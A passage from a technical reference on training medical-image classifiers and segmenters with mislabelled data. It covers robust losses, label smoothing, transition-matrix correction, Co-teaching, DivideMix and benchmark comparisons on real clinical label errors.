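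Mean absolute error also learns slowly. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on correctly labelled photographs in 100 classes. Mean absolute error needed 2,000 epochs to reach a lower accuracy than cross-entropy reached in seven. At the start, every class has a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient on the labelled class's score is only about 0.02, whether the label is right or wrong. A yes-or-no task avoids this problem at first because each class starts at about 0.5. But if a finding occurs in 2% of films, the network soon learns to give every film a probability near 0.02. The gradient from a true positive is then about 0.04, compared with 0.98 under cross-entropy, and the network may never learn the finding.

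Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy loss is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Its formula is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ nears 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at $q = 1$. They also tested a truncated version, in which an image stops contributing to training when $p$ is below 0.5.

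Symmetric cross-entropy keeps a small amount of cross-entropy for learning and adds a "reverse" term, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* after finding that, with 40% wrong labels, ordinary training memorised errors in the easy classes while it was still learning the hard ones. In a ten-class photograph task, one class ended at about 60% accuracy and another above 90%. The reverse term contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a constant. If the constant is −6, the term equals $6(1-p)$, and if it is −2, the term is exactly the mean absolute error.

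The weighting of the two terms has to suit the dataset. For 100 classes, Wang and colleagues multiplied cross-entropy by 6 and reduced the reverse term to $0.4(1-p)$. The reverse term then contributes at most about 6% of the gradient, so the loss is nearly the same as cross-entropy. A robust loss doesn't require a noise rate or a second network, but choosing its constants requires some trustworthy validation labels.

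### Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves the loss alone and softens the label. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $r$, the new label is

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{K}$$

Label smoothing spreads a fraction $r$ of each label evenly across all classes. With three classes and $r = 0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In a two-class task with $r = 0.1$, "pneumonia" becomes 95% pneumonia and 5% no pneumonia. Raising the predicted probability beyond 0.95 no longer lowers the loss, which removes part of the incentive to memorise. But smoothing hardly weakens the effect of a label that contradicts a confident prediction. If the network gives the other class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its output scores (logits) falls only from 0.99 to 0.94.

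*A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) describes conflicting findings on whether label smoothing helps with wrong labels. An early study found that smoothing corrects some of the noise, and a later one found that it makes predictions too vague when noise is high. The findings are compatible because random errors already smooth the labels. If 5% of labels flip at random, the average label for clear pneumonias is 95% pneumonia, the same as smoothing with $r = 0.1$.

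Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out the best rate for two classes with symmetric noise. If $r^*$ is the best smoothing rate for clean labels and $e$ is the noise rate, the best rate for the noisy labels is

$$r = \frac{r^* - 2e}{1 - 2e}$$

For $r^* = 0.1$, the best smoothing rate is about 0.06 at 2% noise, zero at 5% and −0.5 at 20%. A negative rate exaggerates the label. With three classes and $r = -0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), so lowering the probability of the other classes also reduces the loss. This is risky at the start of training, and the same paper recommends beginning with ordinary cross-entropy and switching later. Since the right amount of smoothing depends on the noise rate, a team that smooths by habit should at least know its noise rate.

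### Loss correction with a transition matrix

Loss correction uses the transition matrix to account for expected labeling errors. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes a forward and a backward version. Forward correction converts the network's prediction of the disease into a prediction of the recorded label, then compares that with the label actually recorded.

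Suppose the records mark 20% of true pneumonias as negative and 5% of healthy patients as positive, as in the invented matrix from the start of this reference. If the network is 90% sure of pneumonia, the probability of a positive label is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.725$$

and the probability of a negative label is 0.275. A negative label therefore costs −log 0.275 = 1.29, where ordinary training would charge −log 0.10 = 2.30. The cost can never exceed −log 0.20 = 1.61, even if the network is certain, because a negative label on a true pneumonia is an ordinary event in these records.

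The correction also removes the shift in predicted probabilities that one-sided errors cause. If 72.5% of a group of similar films have a positive label, the output that best fits those labels is now 0.90, the true probability, so a 50% cut-off still corresponds to a true probability of 50%.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For the same film, the loss becomes 2.45 with a negative label and −0.48 with a positive one. For a true pneumonia, the average is 0.8 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × 2.45 ≈ 0.105, the same loss that a correct label would have produced. The individual losses vary widely, and more so when the labels carry little information. Forward correction avoids the inverse and did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

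A network can memorise wrong labels even when the matrix is correct. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that the corrected loss for any single film is still lowest when the network predicts the recorded label with certainty. For a film recorded as negative, the loss is 1.29 if the network assigns pneumonia a 90% probability and 0.05 if it assigns zero. A network with enough parameters can reach the lower loss by memorising each film's label. The method therefore works best with plenty of data or early stopping.

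Most teams don't know the matrix and have to estimate it. Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network, then look for a "perfect example" of each class, such as a film that certainly shows pneumonia. If the network gives that film an 80% chance of a positive label, the team infers that the records miss 20% of pneumonias. This estimate is wrong when no film is certain. If the clearest film has only a 95% chance of being pneumonia, its chance of a positive label is 76%, and the team would conclude that the records miss 24%. Ma and colleagues note that real datasets lack reliable perfect examples, and they describe two methods that don't need them. T-Revision adjusts a first estimate of the matrix during training. VolMinNet learns the matrix along with the classifier and favours the most compact matrix that fits.

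A related approach adds an extra layer, called a noise adaptation layer, to the end of the network to learn the noise transition matrix during training. Wei and colleagues warn in their review of medical studies that many combinations of classifier and matrix fit the recorded labels equally well, so the result depends on choosing the starting values carefully. A team that has re-read a random sample has a better estimate of the matrix than any of these methods provides.

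These methods usually assume class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Suppose the records miss 20% of pneumonias overall but 60% of the faint ones, and wrongly label 5% of films without pneumonia as positive. A group of faint films with a 90% true probability of pneumonia then gets positive labels 36.5% of the time. Forward correction with the overall matrix raises the estimated probability to 42%, which is closer to 90% but still below a 50% cut-off.

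### Reweighting and curriculum learning

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight $w_i$ that reflects how much the team trusts the label:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, and a scoring rule gives correct labels an average weight of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, the wrong labels' share of the total weight falls from 10% to 3.6%. Generalised cross-entropy does something similar without a separate score. It amounts to cross-entropy with each example weighted by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$, a film whose label the model gives a probability of only 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.04.

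The weight given to each training image can come from its loss, the model's uncertainty or a second network. MentorNet trains an extra network to assign weights to the main network's images. If a team has a subset with clean labels, it can use gradients instead. For each batch, it compares how each noisy image would change the network's parameters with how the clean images would change them. Noisy images that would change the parameters in a similar direction get a large weight.

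Curriculum learning introduces training examples in order of difficulty. A team might train briefly on all the images, rank them by loss, continue for several epochs on the third with the lowest loss, and then add the other two thirds one at a time. The network then learns the common pattern from the reliable labels before it trains further on the doubtful ones.

Both techniques have trouble with correct labels on unusual cases. Wei and colleagues observe that the related field of hard-example mining emphasises the same high-loss images that noise-handling methods suppress. They recommend lowering a suspect image's weight or revising its label rather than deleting it, because a case given a low weight by mistake still has some influence.

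### Sample selection: Co-teaching

Sample selection leaves suspect images out of the update altogether. The best-known method is Co-teaching (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), in which two networks choose training images for each other. The steps below use a noise rate of 20%.

1. The computer sets up two networks with the same design and different random starting numbers.
2. It draws a batch of 128 images and calculates each network's loss on every image.
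3. For each network, it picks the images with the smallest losses. In the first epoch it keeps nearly all of them.
4. It updates the first network using only the second network's picks, and the second network using only the first's.
5. After each epoch it lowers the share it keeps, to 90% by epoch 5 and 80% by epoch 10. From then on it uses about 102 images of each batch.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 to the end of training, which was 200 epochs in the original experiments.

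If $\tau$ is the noise rate, the share of examples kept at epoch $t$ is $1 - \tau \cdot \min(t/10,\, 1)$. The share can start high because wrong labels do little damage in the first epochs. It falls before the model begins memorising wrong labels, because examples with memorised labels have a small loss and would be kept.

Exchanging images between the networks slows the build-up of mistakes. If a single network chose its own training images, a mislabelled image that it selected once would have a smaller loss afterwards and be selected again. The other network started from different weights, so it is less likely to have fitted the same image. Han and colleagues compare this to students finding errors more easily in a classmate's exam paper than in their own. The two networks tend to become more similar during training, so a later version, Co-teaching+, updates them only on images where their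 predictions differ.

Co-teaching requires the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. Li and Tarroni (2024), in *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, estimate it from the losses. They took five medical image datasets, added random errors at known rates, trained ordinary networks and recorded the distribution of losses. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the noise rate from the share of images in each of 1,000 loss ranges, the number of images and the number of classes. For a new dataset, they train once, remove slightly fewer images than the estimated number of mislabeled ones, and train again with a robust loss.

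The regression has more than 1,000 coefficients and was trained only on randomly scattered errors, so its estimate of the noise rate may be poor for a dataset with clinical errors. Re-reading a random sample measures the rate directly.

Dropping high-loss images can discard the positives for a rare finding even when the noise rate is set correctly. If a finding occurs in 2% of films, a batch of 128 contains two or three positives on average. Early in training these have the largest losses in the batch, so a rule that drops 26 images can remove all of them, batch after batch. Ma and colleagues' MedSSL, a set of changes to semi-supervised methods, sets a separate threshold for each class to avoid this.

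### Relabelling with semi-supervised learning: DivideMix

A network can learn from an image's appearance even without its label. Semi-supervised learning trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, and *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses it to learn from the images that Co-teaching would drop.

1. **Warm-up.** Train two networks on all the data with ordinary cross-entropy, for 10 epochs in a ten-class task.
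2. **Score.** For each network, fit two bell curves to the losses of all images. The probability $w$ that an image belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. **Divide.** Keep the labels with $w$ of at least 0.5 and discard the others, but keep all the images. Each network trains on the division that came from the other.
4. **Refine the kept labels.** Average the network's predictions over two altered copies of the image, such as shifted or mirrored versions, to get $p$. The new label is $wy + (1-w)p$.
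5. **Guess the discarded labels.** Average the predictions of both networks.
6. **Sharpen.** Push each new label towards its most likely class.
7. **Mix and train.** Blend random pairs of images and their labels, and update the network on the blends. Return to step 2 at the next epoch.

Suppose an image is labeled "no pneumonia", $w$ is 0.7 and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. The refined label is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% pneumonia, and sharpening lowers it to 12%. If $w$ were 0.3, the method would discard the label and average the two networks' predictions. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 85% pneumonia, which sharpening would raise to 97%. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the blending of recorded and predicted labels in step 4 "label refurbishment". Simpler methods also use this blending.

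When label errors depend on the class, the network fits them quickly during warm-up. Nearly all losses then drop close to zero, and the bell curves can't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore add a penalty for confident predictions during warm-up to keep the losses spread out. The division is still unreliable when correct and wrong labels have similar losses, and in Li and Wang's experiments on skin images, the losses of the two groups overlapped by more than half.

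DivideMix also assumes that all classes are equally common, which is usually false in clinical data. To stop the networks from assigning every image to one class, it adds a term to the loss that is lowest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes. In a two-class task where 2% of films show the finding, a network with the correct average prediction of 2% incurs a penalty of 1.27. This is larger than the cross-entropy of a network that gives both classes equal probability on every film, which is 0.69. The term therefore pushes the networks to predict the finding in far too many films. A team can replace the even split with the class shares from its own audit.

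The method has many other settings, including the weight given to the guessed labels, which the researchers chose from four values using a small validation set. In practice, it therefore needs some trustworthy labels. It also takes roughly twice the computing time of ordinary training.

### Models of individual annotators

When a dataset records who gave each label, a team can estimate a separate transition matrix for every reader. Han and colleagues mention an early version, the two-coin model, which treats each reader's label as the toss of one biased coin if the patient has the disease and a different one if not. A later extension lets the bias vary with the image. In deep networks, a "crowd layer" after the output works like the noise adaptation layer, but with one matrix per reader.

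The network predicts the true class, and each reader's confusion matrix converts that prediction into the probability of each answer the reader could give. Suppose the network is 90% sure of pneumonia. Reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and reader B has 60% and 80%. If A answers "no pneumonia", the probability of that answer is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.187, and the loss is 1.68. For the same answer from B, the probability is 0.44 and the loss is 0.82. Training therefore fits the network more closely to the better reader's labels.

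The approach resembles the Dawid–Skene method but uses the network's prediction for each image in place of the overall class frequency. The model pools information across similar films, so it can learn something about readers even when few films have several labels. Like Dawid–Skene, it fails when readers make the same mistake. It also goes wrong if each reader labelled a different kind of patient, since a reader who saw only severe cases would seem prone to answering "yes". Randomly assigning films to readers prevents this second problem.

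### Using a small clean subset

A clean subset can be used to adjust the training labels as well as to tune settings. Wei and colleagues describe a meta-learning method that trains a network on soft labels, which are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The method measures the network's loss on the clean subset, changes the soft labels in the direction that would have lowered that loss, and repeats the process. Another option is to relabel the data with a dedicated classifier.

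*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* describes a more transparent procedure for two-class tasks that works with any classifier. Every case in the clean subset has both its original label and an expert label.

1. From the clean subset, estimate $b$, the share of ill patients recorded as healthy, and $a$, the share of healthy patients recorded as ill.
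2. On the large noisy dataset, train a model to predict the probability of a positive record.
3. Calculate the cut-off that corresponds to a true probability of 50%, which is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{b-a}{2}$. With $b = 0.20$ and $a = 0.05$ it is 0.425.
4. Choose a safety margin, such as 0.05. Label every film above 0.475 as pneumonia and every film below 0.375 as no pneumonia, whatever the record says.
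5. Send the films in between to experts, or give them temporary labels.
6. Train the final classifier on all the films.

To assign temporary labels, the method converts each film's predicted record probability into the probability that the film truly shows pneumonia, then uses that probability to draw a label at random in each epoch. A film with a predicted record probability of 0.44 has a true probability of (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 52%, so it is labeled as pneumonia in about half the epochs. A fixed label would train the network to treat this uncertain case as certain. The method can also let $a$ and $b$ vary from film to film by training models on the clean subset to predict which labels are wrong, but that takes many more checked cases.

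The safety margin has to be wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the error rates. In the invented audit of 10,000 X-rays, the share of missed pneumonias could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. With $a$ fixed at 0.05, the cut-off could then be anywhere from 0.365 to 0.465, so a margin of 0.05 around 0.425 is slightly too small. The paper chooses the margin by cross-validation on the clean subset.

A team must also account for how it picked the clean cases. The audit re-read 200 films recorded as pneumonia and 400 recorded as negative, and found 137 true pneumonias, 9 of which had been recorded as negative. Simple counting, as in the paper's formula, would give a miss rate of 7% instead of 20% and a false-positive rate of 16% instead of 5%, which would move the cut-off from 0.425 to about 0.545. The audit avoided this error by scaling each recorded class back to its real size.

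The procedure assumes that the experts are right and that the errors they found are typical of those in the rest of the data. If either assumption fails badly, the final classifier could be worse than one trained on the clean subset alone, so a team should train both and compare them.

### Errors in outlines

Most of these methods treat each label as a separate item, which suits diagnoses better than outlines. In an outline, wrong pixels lie next to each other. If a reader draws a circular lesion with a radius of 20 pixels as a circle with a radius of 22, the label contains 264 false pixels, all in a thin ring. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, they make up 0.1% of the background. A single transition matrix would give every background pixel a 0.1% chance of error, although the chance is 100% inside the ring and zero elsewhere. Loss correction would hardly change the result.

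In *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Fu, Guo and Shi (2026) also find the usual class-flipping noise inadequate for outlines. They test their method on labels that they shrink or expand, and on outlines from a model trained on another dataset, which tend to have consistent errors.

Sample selection has a different problem, because image blur gives pixels near an edge high losses even when the outline is perfect. A rule that drops high-loss pixels mostly drops the edge, which the network most needs to learn. Several methods therefore use neighbouring pixels or a second model. Fu and colleagues list one that checks whether pairs of pixels belong to the same class, and another that corrects outlines with the network's own predictions from before it memorises errors.

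Fu and colleagues' own method alters the image instead of the label. After a warm-up, the program can brighten or darken each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by up to 30%, or leave it unchanged. It receives a reward when the new outline overlaps the label better than the previous one did, and the reward also includes a term for the outline's shape. Because the training labels are noisy, the overlap part of the reward encourages the program to reproduce their errors, and only the shape term could work against this. As printed, the shape term increases the reward when the outline has more separate pieces and rougher edges. The researchers presumably meant to subtract it, which would favour a single smooth shape. That is reasonable for an adrenal gland but would discourage the program from marking a second tumour.

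Lesions that annotators miss entirely need separate treatment. A missed lesion with a radius of 5 pixels covers only 79 pixels, or 0.03% of the image, so it barely affects a pixel-level noise rate, but the network still learns that such a lesion is background. Robust losses help if the network has seen enough similar lesions with correct outlines, because its confident prediction then outweighs the missing label. Patrini and colleagues mention earlier work on aerial photographs that explicitly modelled omitted and misplaced labels, and medical teams can make the same distinction. A reader can check in seconds whether a confident prediction far from any outlined lesion is a missed lesion, but a two-pixel disagreement at an edge is usually not worth checking.

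### Needs and assumptions compared

| Family | Noise rate or matrix | Clean labels | Networks | Assumption about the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust losses | Not needed | To choose constants | One | Among similar images, the correct label is the most common |
| Label smoothing | Rough noise rate, to choose the amount | To choose the amount | One | Errors are few and evenly scattered |
| Loss correction | Transition matrix | Best way to estimate the matrix | One, often trained twice | The chance of error depends only on the true class |
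| Reweighting and curriculum learning | Not needed | For gradient-based weights | One, sometimes with a mentor | Low-trust images are mislabelled, not just difficult |
| Sample selection (Co-teaching) | Noise rate | Not needed if the rate is known | Two | Networks learn correct labels before wrong ones |
| Relabelling with semi-supervised learning (DivideMix) | Not needed | To choose settings | Two | Losses fall into two groups, and classes are equally common |
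| Annotator models | Estimated for each reader | Helpful for finding shared errors | One | Readers err independently, at rates that depend on the true class |
| Correction from a clean subset | Estimated from the subset | Essential | One, trained in several stages | Errors in the checked cases are typical of the rest |
| Outline methods | Varies | Varies | One or two | Errors lie near edges, and most lesions have an outline |

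## How well the methods do on real clinical errors

Most noise-handling methods became known for their results on everyday photographs whose labels researchers had deliberately corrupted. Ma and colleagues tested ten of these methods on medical images in LNMBench, a benchmark published in December 2025, and compared each with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Images for training | Classes | Source of the wrong labels |
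|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 89,996 | 9, similar in size | Added by the researchers |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 7,008 | 7, very unequal | Added by the researchers |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 11,959 | 8, unequal | Added by the researchers |
| OrganCMNIST (organs on CT) | 13,000 | 11, unequal | Added by the researchers |
| DRTiD (retina) | 1,600 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | Community health workers |
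| Kaggle DR+ (retina) | Not given | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | Original graders |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Not given | 5 findings | Software that read the reports |

The ten methods are T-Revision, VolMinNet, symmetric cross-entropy, Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, DivideMix, CDR, CoDis, JoCoR and DISC. CDR concentrates updates on the parameters that matter most for fitting correct labels. CoDis and JoCoR use pairs of networks to select images, as Co-teaching does, and DISC relabels images whose labels appear wrong, as DivideMix does. The researchers trained a 50-layer network three times with each method, using a different random seed each time.

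### Which epoch counts as the final model

Because networks memorise wrong labels late in training, a method's score depends on the epoch at which it is measured. Ma and colleagues report three scores for each method. The best-epoch score is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, an upper limit that a team could reach only by looking at the test labels. The validation score is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on a validation set with noisy labels, which is how most teams would choose an epoch. The last-epochs score is the average test accuracy over the final five epochs, when a network has had plenty of time to memorise the wrong labels.

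The choice changes the ranking. These accuracies are for the colon tissue set with 50% instance-dependent noise, which here means that the researchers gave randomly chosen images a wrong but plausible class.

| Method | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation set | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
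| CDR | 81.7% | 81.7% | 59.1% |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| DISC | 86.8% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| DivideMix | 92.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

DivideMix beats ordinary training by 26 points in the last epochs but by only 12 with the validation score. Symmetric cross-entropy is slightly worse than ordinary training on one measure and the best of all ten methods on the other. The paper's overall ranking uses the last epochs, which favours methods that keep a network from getting worse during a long run, a benefit that matters less to a team that stops training early.

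With the validation score, the artificial errors give this picture:

| Dataset and noise rate | Ordinary training | Symmetric cross-entropy | Co-teaching | DISC | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, 20% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Colon tissue, 50% | 76.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| Skin, 20% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% | 80.3% | 72.4% |
| Skin, 50% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 68.7% | 66.8% |
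| Blood cells, 20% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Blood cells, 50% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| Organs, 20% | 89.3% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| Organs, 50% | 68.1% | 80.1% | 81.9% | 80.7% | 82.3% |

With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching and DivideMix gain 12 to 15 points over ordinary training on every dataset except the skin lesions. With 20% wrong, the gains are a few points at most, and several methods do worse than ordinary training. With 90% wrong, every method fails, as any method must when the wrong labels are mainly lookalike classes and far outnumber the right ones.

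### Why the skin lesions went wrong

On the skin set with 20% label noise, standard training had 80.0% accuracy in the last epochs, Co-teaching 73.1% and DivideMix 66.7%. Ordinary moles make up 6,705 of the set's 10,015 images, so a program that always answered "mole" would score about 67%, roughly the same as DivideMix.

Ma and colleagues examined the failure class by class. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled moles, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, the two rarest classes. Its accuracy on both was zero. Co-teaching treats images with low losses as correctly labelled, and the correctly labelled images in these two classes had higher losses than most mislabelled images elsewhere. DISC similarly lost all the correctly labelled dermatofibromas, because the network's confidence in them dropped as it fitted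 the wrong labels.

To test whether class imbalance was the cause, the researchers removed images from the colon tissue set until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. At 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC still beat ordinary training on overall accuracy but did worse on the rare classes. CDR, which discards no images, did better than ordinary training in every class.

Li and Wang compared eight methods on their larger skin collection and found the same failure. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the methods.

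| Method | No added errors | 40% changed at random | 40% changed to a similar diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| Co-teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| DivideMix | 62.1% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Agreement filter | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |

Early-learning regularisation discourages a network from moving away from its early predictions. The agreement filter trains a simple classifier on all the images, then trains a second one only on the images where the first classifier's prediction matches the label. It then repeats the filtering once.

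When 40% of labels were changed to a similar diagnosis, Co-teaching found none of the dermatofibromas, vascular lesions or squamous cell carcinomas (a type of cancer). Its overall accuracy was still 68%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. Co-teaching did not fail this way on blood cells, where the classes are closer in size.

The best method also depends on the kind of error. Early-learning regularisation leads by almost four points when errors are random, but trails the agreement filter by more than three when errors confuse similar-looking classes. Both differences are statistically significant. Teams rarely know how noisy their labels are, so the results on labels with no added errors, in the first column, matter too. On those labels, DivideMix, Co-teaching and early-learning regularisation lowered scores by five or six points, and label smoothing did not lower them.

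Li and Wang recommend agreement over loss as a sign that a label is correct, but their results only partly support this. When both rules kept the same number of images, the low-loss rule chose a cleaner set than the agreement rule under random errors (95% of labels correct against 82%) and under lookalike errors (82% against 79%). The practical advantage of the agreement rule is that it can be used without knowing the noise rate.

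### Errors that clinicians and software really made

The results are much less favourable on LNMBench's three datasets with real errors. The table shows the validation score, then the last-epochs score, for each.

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.4% / 46.4% | 67.2% / 65.6% | 34.3% / 37.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 55.1% / 56.0% | 65.5% / 65.9% | 38.2% / 40.5% |
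| CDR | 52.6% / 50.8% | 67.5% / 67.9% | 35.8% / 38.0% |
| VolMinNet | 47.7% / 47.5% | 57.4% / 54.2% | 39.4% / 28.6% |
| Co-teaching | 36.9% / 38.3% | 62.8% / 62.4% | 35.8% / 35.3% |
| DISC | 44.3% / 45.2% | 53.9% / 54.0% | 33.6% / 31.4% |
| DivideMix | 52.7% / 41.1% | 67.4% / 54.0% | 33.6% / 21.2% |
| DISC, modified by the researchers | 58.2% / 57.2% | 68.9% / 68.5% | 41.2% / 40.7% |

Across three datasets, the ten published methods beat ordinary training in 8 of 30 comparisons on the validation score and 8 of 30 on the last-epochs score. With a noisy validation set, none of the ten beat ordinary training on DRTiD, where experts had agreed on the test grades. Stopping early improved ordinary training by 13 points on that dataset, more than any of the ten methods gained over it in the last epochs.

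Ma and colleagues' description of these results differs slightly from their table. They write that only symmetric cross-entropy beat ordinary training in the last epochs on DRTiD, but in the table VolMinNet, CDR and Co-teaching+ beat it too. They also report a gap of 15.45 points between CDR's validation and last-epochs scores on DRTiD, but the gap in the table is 1.8 points.

The selection methods failed on the retinal photographs much as they had on skin images. DISC classified healthy eyes well but almost nothing else. On Kaggle DR+, several scores for DISC, DivideMix, Co-teaching+ and CoDis are within 0.01 points of 54%. That is probably the share of healthy eyes in the test set, so a model that labeled every eye healthy would get the same score.

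On CheXpert, six of the ten methods beat ordinary training on the validation score, but the evidence is weak. The researchers counted uncertain labels as negative and kept only films with a single finding, which excludes the many patients with several, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. About half of the published CheXpert scores are exact multiples of 1/137, which suggests that only 137 test films were left. In that case, each film changes the score by 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval around a score of 40% extends about 8 points either way.

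CheXpert is also the only dataset where ordinary training did worse when the noisy validation set was used to choose the model than in its last epochs. This may be because the validation set has the same software errors as the training set, so selection favors networks that have learned them, but the gap is only about four films.

### What the benchmark leaves open

LNMBench tested none of the methods designed for medical data, because their code was not public, so its poor results on real errors apply only to general-purpose methods. The researchers used each method's published optimiser and learning rate, and a team that tuned them on its own data might do better. They report overall accuracy, which hides poor performance on rare classes, although they plot accuracy per class for some methods. They acknowledge that Kaggle DR+ lacks ground-truth labels, so errors in the test grades may make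 the comparison less reliable.

The artificial errors also contain a little information about the test set, because the network that chose the plausible wrong classes was trained on the test images. Every method received the same labels, which limits the effect on the comparison between them.

### Methods adapted to medical data

MedSSL, the repair that Ma and colleagues propose for DISC and DivideMix, uses label smoothing in the warm-up phase, adds the reverse term from symmetric cross-entropy, and sets each class's confidence threshold according to the logarithm of its size. If the threshold is 0.9 for a common class with 1,000 images and 0.6 for a rare one with 10, a class with 100 images gets 0.75. (As printed, the formula gives the rare-class threshold to the most common class, so anyone who reimplements it should swap the two.)

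The changes, which protect the rare classes, raised DISC's last-epochs score by 9 to 14 points on the three real datasets and made it the best method on all of them by that score. By the validation score, it beats the runner-up by 1.4 points on Kaggle DR+ and 1.7 on CheXpert, but is 1.1 points behind ordinary training on DRTiD. The researchers describe the gains as marginal, but the modified DISC still has the strongest result of any method in the benchmark.

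A more unusual approach builds resistance to label noise into the classifier. In *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits*, Epa, Epa and colleagues (2026) compress the output of a fixed pretrained network to eight numbers and classify them with a small simulated quantum circuit, whose output can change only gradually as those numbers change. With 50% symmetric noise on colon tissue, the circuit reached 89.8%, while an ordinary layer of almost the same size reached 79.0%. The two performed equally well on clean labels.

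The control experiment is careful, but the comparison with other methods is weaker. The best competing method listed for that test scored 58.0%, a figure the researchers took from an earlier publication. Ordinary training in LNMBench, which used a noisy validation set to decide when to stop, reached 93.0% on the same dataset at the same nominal noise rate, though the images were sharper and slightly fewer labels may have been wrong. With 20% instance-dependent noise, ordinary training in LNMBench beat the quantum circuit on all four datasets by 3.9 to 7.7 points. The circuit missed most of the rare skin lesions, and Epa and colleagues say it does not solve class imbalance.

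### Outlines from several hospitals

In June 2026, Bujotzek and colleagues ran the main comparison on real errors in outlines. They studied federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends only the adjusted network to a central server. The standard procedure, FedAvg, averages the copies and has no protection against wrong labels.

The researchers compared it with four noise-handling methods. FedA3I weights hospitals differently depending on whether their outlines tend to be too large or too small. IOP-FL adapts the shared network to each hospital. FedCorr replaces suspect labels with the shared network's predictions, and FedSelect picks the scans that seem most useful for training. The researchers scored all outlines against clean references using the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas,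 here multiplied by 100.

| Collection | FedAvg, clean labels | FedSelect, clean labels | FedAvg, noisy labels | FedSelect, noisy labels | IOP-FL, noisy labels | FedCorr, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 56.4 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Retinal structures | 93.2 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 74.4 |
| Prostate tissue | 32.1 | 37.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 35.0 |
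| Tumours in mice | 92.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| Tumours on MRI | 81.2 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| Breast tumours on MRI | 68.3 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Average | 70.6 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 64.2 |

FedSelect ranked first overall, followed by IOP-FL, FedAvg and then the other two methods. FedSelect's average lead over FedAvg was 1.3 points with noisy labels and 1.5 with clean ones, so most of its advantage seems to come from better training in general, not from resistance to wrong outlines. FedCorr's lead on prostate tissue shows the same pattern, since it also scored 39.1 there with clean labels.

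The statistical tests gave similar results. Over some 3,260 cases, only IOP-FL improved the Dice score significantly, and its average gain per case was between 0.03 and 1.0 points, depending on how the noisy labels were distributed. FedSelect found the right number of separate lesions slightly more often than FedAvg, and the gain was significant in every scenario, including with clean labels. FedAvg ranked best on edge position in two of the four scenarios. The researchers chose the settings of the noise-handling methods by average validation score on these six collections, which gave those methods a small advantage over FedAvg.

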